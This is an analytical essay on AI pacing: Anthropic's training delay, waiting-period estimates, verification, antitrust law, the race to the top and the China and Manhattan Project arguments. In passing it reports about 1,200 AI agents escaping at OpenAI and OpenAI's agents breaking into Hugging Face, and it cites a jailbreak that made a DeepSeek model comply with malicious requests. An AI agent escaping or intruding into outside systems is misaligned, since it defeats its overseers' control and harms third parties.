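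This is reassuring only if a short slowdown is enough. The AI Futures Project thinks safety needs many years, far longer than any American lead. Its *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international agreement. Under its plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

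### What one company can do alone

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

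A six-week delay could set Anthropic's research back by only three days because its researchers kept working with the models they already had. To use an invented figure, if the next model would make their research 5% faster, getting it 42 days late would set them back by 5% of 42 days' progress, or about two days. Amodei may still be right that the delay is expensive, since customers also have to wait longer for the finished model.

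A waiting period has a larger effect if the company applies it to every new model, because each wait slows the research that produces the next model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much this would delay superintelligence. The other estimates below are Lifland's. Those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

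| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
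| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

These figures all come from the same model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they would all be wrong if that model is wrong. Even the longest delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Anthropic's six weeks may be worth more than three days because the company used them to move technical staff to safety work and to set up better-protected computers. A few weeks spent on security might matter a good deal if thieves could take the company's AI model and train it further.

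Investors are thought to make this kind of restraint harder. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists directors' duties to investors among the legal risks of agreeing to slow down. Anthropic has some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Even so, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

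Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't show that investors like delays, since index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, and Anthropic had released new versions of its best models three weeks before the announcement. But investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. Nobody has yet tested how they would react if a company skipped a whole generation of models while its rivals didn't.

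### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Companies that want to slow down together have to decide what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower scores. Developers would agree not to build models that score below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

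Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to respect the limit. They would still welcome the proposal, though they prefer others, such as capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

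Outside reviewers could probably detect that a company had promised to slow down but was racing instead. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such an estimate is too rough to show that a company is 10% over an agreed speed.

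METR could do this because Anthropic gave it access. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes that evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. To check how fast a company is going, evaluators need to see its newest methods and results, the information it most wants to keep from competitors. The company has to trust them not to leak any of it, even by accident, when they move on to a rival.

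Without such access, outsiders have little evidence. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

Unreleased models make slowing down even harder, because rivals may go months without public evidence of how capable a company's best system is. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. About 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped at OpenAI ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's guide.

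Some safety measures add to the secrecy between companies. When a company withholds new models until its filters improve, as Anthropic did in November, fewer people can misuse the models, but competitors can no longer tell whether it has stopped improving them or is using better ones in private. A rule that only delayed releases wouldn't slow research, and would leave companies unsure of each other's progress for longer.

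### The law against agreeing to slow down

American competition law is an obstacle even for companies that trust each other completely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Felstead thinks a court might put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

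The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone else will stop.
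- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, it has a better defence, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might find it illegal per se.

Companies would believe in a pause if it came with firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating. But a plaintiff would use those same measures to prove an illegal agreement.

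Rivals who agree to slow down for safety reasons might still be found to have broken antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages set at three times the harm, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

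Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down, largely on the day of the essay, and that subscribers would get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

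They will have to show that an essay and three approving replies amount to an agreement, which seems difficult if the companies did nothing more. Private conversations may be more useful to them. In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

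Amodei and Altman disagree about how much antitrust law stands in the way. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Current and former antitrust officials mostly sided with Altman. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern.

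The two executives were partly talking about different things. Lehane's talks seem to have been about safety rather than slowing down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such talks to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and warns that the policy doesn't settle whether they may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data, but it leaves the same question open. So Altman is probably right about sharing safety information, and Amodei is probably right that agreeing on a speed is legally dangerous. Even the waiver Amodei asked for mentions only conversations, and companies would need more than that to bind themselves to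 a limit.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at specified levels of capability. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors. The law would also bind developers that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei wants regulation.

### Governments that don't want a slowdown

Trump rejected the September calls and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He wondered why executives would ask for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". When he signed the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A president who believes this has little reason to let American companies slow down, even if all of them ask to.

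Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, distrusts the companies for a different reason. He said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the leading companies would be keeping competitors out. The plaintiffs tell the companies to ask the government for rules, but the people running the government either don't want the rules or suspect the companies' motives for asking.

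Chinese official opinion wasn't encouraging either. The state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei proposed cooperating with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised, but the hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country.

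Some American politicians want the opposite of what Trump wants. On 4 September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to work together on pacing, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), doesn't protect companies from a federal antitrust suit, and a court might declare such an agreement illegal.

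### Helping a rival, or joining it

Companies wouldn't need to enforce a shared limit on the pace of AI development if some of them stopped competing. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI. The charter's example of when this might apply was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

Such a promise could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take many more precautions if its closest follower has promised to drop out. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and whether its values are compatible. A company that considers itself the safest developer will rarely decide that a rival qualifies. If two companies are nearly level, each could also expect the other to stop.

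Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 suggests that the promise still guides it. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about working more safely while continuing to compete. Antitrust law would also complicate the promise. OpenAI may stop competing on its own, but under its charter it would settle the details in agreements with the other project, which would be a competitor. A full merger would at least go through a familiar kind of review, although regulators would be unlikely to welcome one between two of the three leading companies.

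A more drastic proposal is to combine the leading American and allied efforts into one project, probably under government control. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The main argument for it is that Western companies would no longer race each other, so the project could use any lead over China to work on safety. A government might also guard one project's secrets better than several companies guard their own.

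But a single large project might alarm China into speeding up, and would be an obvious target for its spies. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. Several companies can expose one another's abuses and compete for customers, whereas there might be nobody able to resist whoever controlled the only project. They think merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They would rather work on safeguards that help whether there is one project or several.

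Mathematical models of the race make a single project look better than it is because they leave out what its owner might do with AGI. OpenAI's founders faced the same problem on a small scale in 2017, when they agreed on the goal but not on who should be in charge. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would instead spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No single party would then control the technology, but more parties would have to agree to the slowdown and keep to it.

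### Alarm, or protection from competitors

Sceptics think the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's rules would cost established companies little and "strangle new companies in the cradle". It adds that METR, his preferred evaluator, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. AI Central suspects that the accord's signatories wrote rules they already followed so that competitors would have to pay to catch up. Amodei made his first appeal about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility was valuable.

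A rule can help market leaders and still be necessary, so evidence that Anthropic would benefit doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. Some of his proposals would be strange if he only wanted protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. An industry seeking protection usually asks for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. His waiting period also applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would burden the leaders most and give followers time to catch up.

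Executives' positions on the details of future laws should provide more evidence of their motives. If they are mainly alarmed about AI, they will probably accept rules that restrict them more than newcomers, such as caps on the largest research budgets, with exemptions for small developers. If they mainly want protection from competitors, they will probably prefer expensive paperwork that everyone must complete, or restrictions on the freely downloadable models that undercut their prices, and lose interest in bills that would limit their own biggest training runs. They will probably also be reluctant to let independent evaluators publish how fast their AI development is progressing.

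Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. If it did so after a rival had released a better model, the delay would be hard to dismiss as marketing. If it resumes on schedule, we will learn very little, because it would do that whether it had fixed its security or just got the publicity it wanted.

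## Whether a careful developer lowers the overall risk

Amodei writes that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the overall risk from the industry's AI. This is a claim about the company's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens when a developer takes part and what would have happened without it.

A developer can change the overall risk in three ways. It may win in place of a less careful rival, it may make everyone go faster, and its rivals may copy its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing developers' AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a newcomer's has a 15% chance. If the newcomer has a 30% chance of displacing them, the overall risk falls by 30% of the five-point difference, or 1.5 points. If its entry also adds 2 points by making everyone hurry, the risk rises to 20.5%. The newcomer has then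 increased the overall risk unless copying lowers it by more than 0.5 points. Copying helps only in the 70% of cases where a rival still wins, so the rivals' own risk would have to fall from 20% to about 19.3% to offset the increase.

That doesn't sound like much, but the answer is sensitive to how safe the newcomer really is:

| Newcomer's own risk | Replacement saves | Copying must save more than |
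|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | nothing |
| 15% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 0 points | 2 points |
| 25% | −1.5 points | 3.5 points |

A newcomer that is no safer than its rivals can still lower the overall risk, but only if those rivals copy enough of its safety work to offset all the risk it adds by speeding up AI development.

### Whether somebody else would build it

An engineer who refuses to work for a large frontier developer rarely slows it down, because somebody nearly as good will take the job. OpenAI has lost many of its best-known researchers since 2020, yet it made 13 of the 18 models that set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index between March 2023 and June 2026. Anthropic made three and Google two. Departures may hurt smaller developers more. All eleven of Musk's co-founders have left xAI, and its models have fallen further behind, though the departures may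 not be the reason. Grok 4 was within a point of the best model in July 2025, but a year later Grok 4.5 was almost nine points behind, or about seven months at the recent rate of progress.

Companies are harder to replace than employees, since only three have held the record since 2023. But the others have usually caught up within months. These are the times it took the first developer other than OpenAI to equal some of OpenAI's record-setting models:

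| OpenAI's model | First to equal it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | nearly 12 months |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 6–7 weeks |

The scores have a margin of error of a few points, so the exact gaps mean little. Grok 4 had nearly matched o3 after three months.

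These gaps make OpenAI look more replaceable than it was, because the other companies were learning from it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that this might work. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but releasing o1 showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken if o1 hadn't been released. The founders' argument requires that other companies would have led without OpenAI, and fast copying proves only that they can follow.

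The claim that somebody else would build AGI was weakest when founders first relied on it. Very few organisations were trying to build AGI in 2010 or even 2015, and serious researchers were embarrassed to mention it. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, chips would still have become cheaper and somebody would probably have reached the same point, but perhaps many years later. By November 2026, Gul could count dozens of capable developers in China alone. The claim is much truer now, largely because people acted on it.

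The argument that somebody else will go ahead if a careful developer holds back was already fairly true in 2022. That summer Anthropic had a powerful model and Amodei decided not to release it, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months, so Anthropic's restraint delayed such a release very little. But OpenAI's founders had used the same argument themselves.

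### The argument from China

When American executives say that somebody else would build frontier AI, they now usually mean China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. A government could also put a new model to military use within weeks. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself.

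Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In terms of the example above, Anthropic is saying the rivals' risk is a good deal higher than its own. It adds that a close race would make companies in both countries skip precautions, and that America could negotiate about safety more effectively if it were far ahead.

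A lead of that length would be unusual. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. Other measurements disagree about the trend:

- The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
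- Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of just 3% on one benchmark in October 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The best models score above 80 on it, so small differences in score could hide larger ones in ability.

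It is unclear how long a lead Americans would need before they felt able to use it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer, except that a larger lead was always better. Anthropic gives a number, but in the future it hopes for, the lead is still growing in 2028.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing serves no one's interests, not even the likely winner's. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. A rival could steal the model, because AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 keeps out the best-equipped government hackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centre. Very rapid self-improvement might produce an unbeatable lead, but it would also make it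 more likely that no human would control the result.

They then revise the prisoner's dilemma so that each country gets 3 if neither races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers a country never does worse by racing, and it does better if the other races, so their case depends on their claim that racing provokes the other side. If American racing made China certain to race, America would do better to hold back if doing so cut the chance of China racing to below two-thirds. They saw little sign of a real race in 2025, when governments were investing little and developers published many leading models. Since then, Anthropic has reported that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

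Arbel and Tokson argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last, so faster American progress also speeds up China's. If they are right, an American company that speeds up to stay ahead of China also hastens the Chinese government's access to the capabilities that Anthropic fears. They admit that countries have kept leads for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, because these depend on factories and practical know-how. They also concede that self-improving AI could make a lead last, but expect diminishing returns. That part of their case looks weaker than when they published it in May, since AI has begun to speed up its own development.

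Leads in chip technology last, and most of Anthropic's proposals are about chips. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, and prevent them from training on the outputs of American models. These measures would lengthen America's lead by slowing China down, so the argument supports export controls much more strongly than it supports building American AI faster.

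It also does little to justify any particular American company. Without Anthropic, the best American score on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 would have been 161.7 instead of 162.5, a difference of about three weeks of progress. Anthropic may have done more to preserve the lead by lobbying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic kept supporting export controls as OpenAI stopped.

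### The Manhattan Project

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar project, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount. The original Manhattan Project is the best-known case of people building a terrible weapon because they thought somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and had just stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. But in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began, the German army gave up on building a bomb for use in the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere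 near one. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost nobody else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested the first bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan.

The war with Japan was still going, and many of the scientists badly wanted to know whether the bomb would work. But these reasons to carry on weren't the ones that had justified starting. By July 1945 Szilard, who had done so much to begin the project, had no power over it, and he petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

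The Soviet Union did build its own atomic bomb, but partly by copying the Americans, who had built theirs to be first. The bomb it tested in 1949 used a design that its spies had stolen from the United States.

AI companies can test one another's released models, so they know far more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany. But they may be no better than the Allies at stopping when their original reason for building disappears. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would control AGI by itself. By 2026 several companies were close together at the frontier, so that was no longer a realistic prospect, but OpenAI was training larger models than ever.

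### How much newcomers speed everyone up

OpenAI almost certainly made Google hurry. Google already had most of the technology, including a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it was reluctant to release. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two AI laboratories in April. Even with Google hurrying, nobody equalled GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index for nearly a year, so without OpenAI a model that capable would probably have taken even longer to appear.

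Reasoning models are the other good example. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since o1 appeared, compared with six for models that don't reason. Suppose that without OpenAI, another company would have made the same discovery six months later. The frontier would then be four points lower, which is about three and a half months of progress at the faster rate. If the delay had been two years, AI would now be more than a year behind.

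Anthropic's direct effect looks smaller. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 beat the previous records by 0.3 to 1.2 points, or three weeks to two and a half months of progress at the time. These margins understate how far ahead Anthropic has sometimes been, because it held Mythos back for four months. They also leave out the pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals by winning their customers, hiring their researchers and raising money on a scale they have to match.

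Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has listed things that Anthropic does to speed up AI. According to Mowshowitz, the list includes designing its own chips, signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spending heavily on automating AI research. Any developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to do things like these, so if Anthropic's strategy requires being at the frontier, it also requires speeding up AI.

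One defence is that speed did little harm in the early years. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about the dangers from the models of 2023, safety research lost little time when developers reached useful models sooner. But governments also lost time to respond. California's legislators took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass the state's first law on frontier AI.

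### The race to the top

Amodei describes a *race to the top*, in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses market forces to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract good researchers, so competitors have to match those practices. When Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can oversee the industry better. Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

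Hiring is his favourite example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what researchers care about.

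Amodei admits there is "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to pull the others up, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example takes the lead, which doubles its chance of displacing its rivals to 60% and the harm from acceleration to 4 points. Displacing rivals now lowers the risk by 3 points, so rivals copying the newcomer must lower it by more than 1 point. But a rival now decides the outcome in only 40% of cases, so the rivals' own risk must fall by more than 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 before. Leading is therefore worth it only if it makes the company's influence on its rivals several times as strong.

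Amodei writes in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This fits poorly with a remark on Calvin's list, Anthropic's statement after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research. The plan depends on that lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month. CA23 still grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

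### What rivals have copied

Written safety frameworks are the best-known practice to have spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and New York passed a similar law. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts this spread among the policy's successes, though he thinks Anthropic later broke important promises in it.

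The frameworks might have spread without Anthropic. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain why rivals adopted similar ones. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the evaluators now known as METR were promoting such frameworks to the whole industry. Similar frameworks would therefore probably have appeared within a year or so. Anthropic likely sped up their arrival and influenced their form, notably the idea of tying stricter safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities.

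Anthropic was small and not in the lead at the time. It was worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and none of its models had yet held the record on Epoch AI's index. If the frameworks are the main success of the race to the top, they are evidence that a company doesn't need to lead for its rivals to copy it.

Embedded evaluators are clearer evidence of copying. When Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the idea, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. OpenAI might have done something similar anyway after its agents broke into Hugging Face, since METR had already investigated that incident. But giving outsiders an employee's access goes well beyond letting them investigate one incident, and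 OpenAI seems unlikely to have offered it that same week without Anthropic's commitment. Both companies have so far provided less than they promised.

Practices that reduce sales seem to spread less well. In October 2026 Amodei answered Calvin with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but set Anthropic back. One was its unusually strict filter for dangerous biology. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that rivals sometimes use this filter as a selling point against Anthropic. This is the opposite of a race to the top, since the rivals gain customers by not copying the safeguard. Another decision was to delay Mythos, which he said probably lost Anthropic much of its several-month lead.

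Companies will copy a safeguard if its benefits with researchers, customers and the public outweigh its drawbacks for the business. Otherwise, a law has to require it. The main benefit of the race to the top may be that it makes such laws easier to pass, because a company can hardly call a rule impossible to follow when a competitor already follows it.

Loopholes can also spread from one developer to another. OpenAI adopted its clause about less careful rivals six months after Anthropic adopted a similar one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, but the evidence that it did is much like the evidence that the frameworks spread.

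### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example influences other companies, but he considers its standard "woefully inadequate". Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and it draws its rivals into both races. If the safeguards they copy aren't enough to prevent a disaster, they reach superintelligence sooner and the safeguards fail anyway. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's strategy makes sense only if competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small. Amodei believes they can and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out that they can't.

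The best reply is that a standard can be too low and still be better than what rivals would have had otherwise. Suppose half of the rivals' 20% risk comes from misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and copied filters prevent a tenth of that. The rivals' risk then falls by one point, and copying lowers the overall risk by 0.7 points, more than the half point needed in the first example. A weak standard can also become stricter. California turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties within about two years, and legislators can tighten those duties.

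This reply works for dangers that each extra precaution reduces a little. Filters and better security reduce misuse, so the race to the top has probably helped there. The reply fails if most of the danger comes from losing control of superintelligence and nobody knows how to prevent that. Copying filters would then barely reduce the risk, and the acceleration would still raise it by 2 points. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe supports Mowshowitz here. Even then, Anthropic could do good by using its influence to get everyone to slow down, as Amodei has been trying to do since September.

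### Stopping after having started

Even if a developer raised the risk by entering the field, leaving might not lower it. A developer that closes can't take back the methods its rivals have learned or the money it drew into the industry, and many of its staff would go to those rivals. Someone could therefore consistently think that Anthropic should never have started but shouldn't close now.

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to a strategy he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which careful companies and their employees should quit even if others don't. He would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants people who understand the danger to be working inside the leading companies, and a campaign urging them to leave would drive them out. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anybody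 helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect.

Both could be right, one about individual employees and the other about companies. An engineer who resigns publicly does the company little harm and may change some minds. A careful company that closes gives up its influence over its rivals and hands them its customers, and it can do this only once. Closing would have the most effect if governments were already close to agreeing on a pause, because they could point to a leading developer that had shown it was serious.

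## When confidence in one's own project is warranted

A founder who builds AGI to make it safer has to believe that the company can build it, that it can do so more safely than its rivals, and that the people in charge will use the resulting power well. If these beliefs are independent, a founder who is 80% sure of each should be only about 51% sure of all three.

These beliefs need different evidence. A company that has trained leading models has good reason to think it can train the next one, but that record doesn't show that it is careful. To know that it is safer than its rivals, it has to know a lot about them. How its leaders would use AGI depends on their characters and on who could stop them, and no benchmark measures either.

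The consequences of being wrong also differ. If a founder is wrong about being able to build AGI, investors lose their money. If the founder can build it but is wrong about being more careful than competitors, or about not abusing it, everybody may suffer. Founders usually have the weakest evidence for this second kind of belief, although it should require the strongest because it puts other people in danger.

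### Why founders think well of their chances

In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs published in 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave a business like theirs such good odds. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, cites a study of American manufacturers in which over 60% of new entrants had left the market within five years and almost 80% within ten.

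Failures alone don't prove overconfidence, since a founder might sensibly accept a 20% chance of success if success pays enough. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo therefore tested entry decisions in the laboratory, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The experimenters ranked the entrants and divided $50 among as many as the market had room for, with more for the higher ranks. The other entrants lost $10 each, and people who stayed out neither gained nor lost money. The ranking was random in half of the rounds, and in the other half it depended on a quiz or puzzles that people would do at the end.

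When only the top four entrants make money, nine entrants break even as a group, because four share $50 and the other five lose $10 each. If a tenth person enters, the group loses $10. People entered more often when their rank depended on skill than when it depended on luck, although skill can't put more people in the top four.

For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people in advance that those who were good at trivia about sports or current events could earn more. Excess entry was greater in these sessions, and the volunteers lost money on average in the skill rounds. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had also volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

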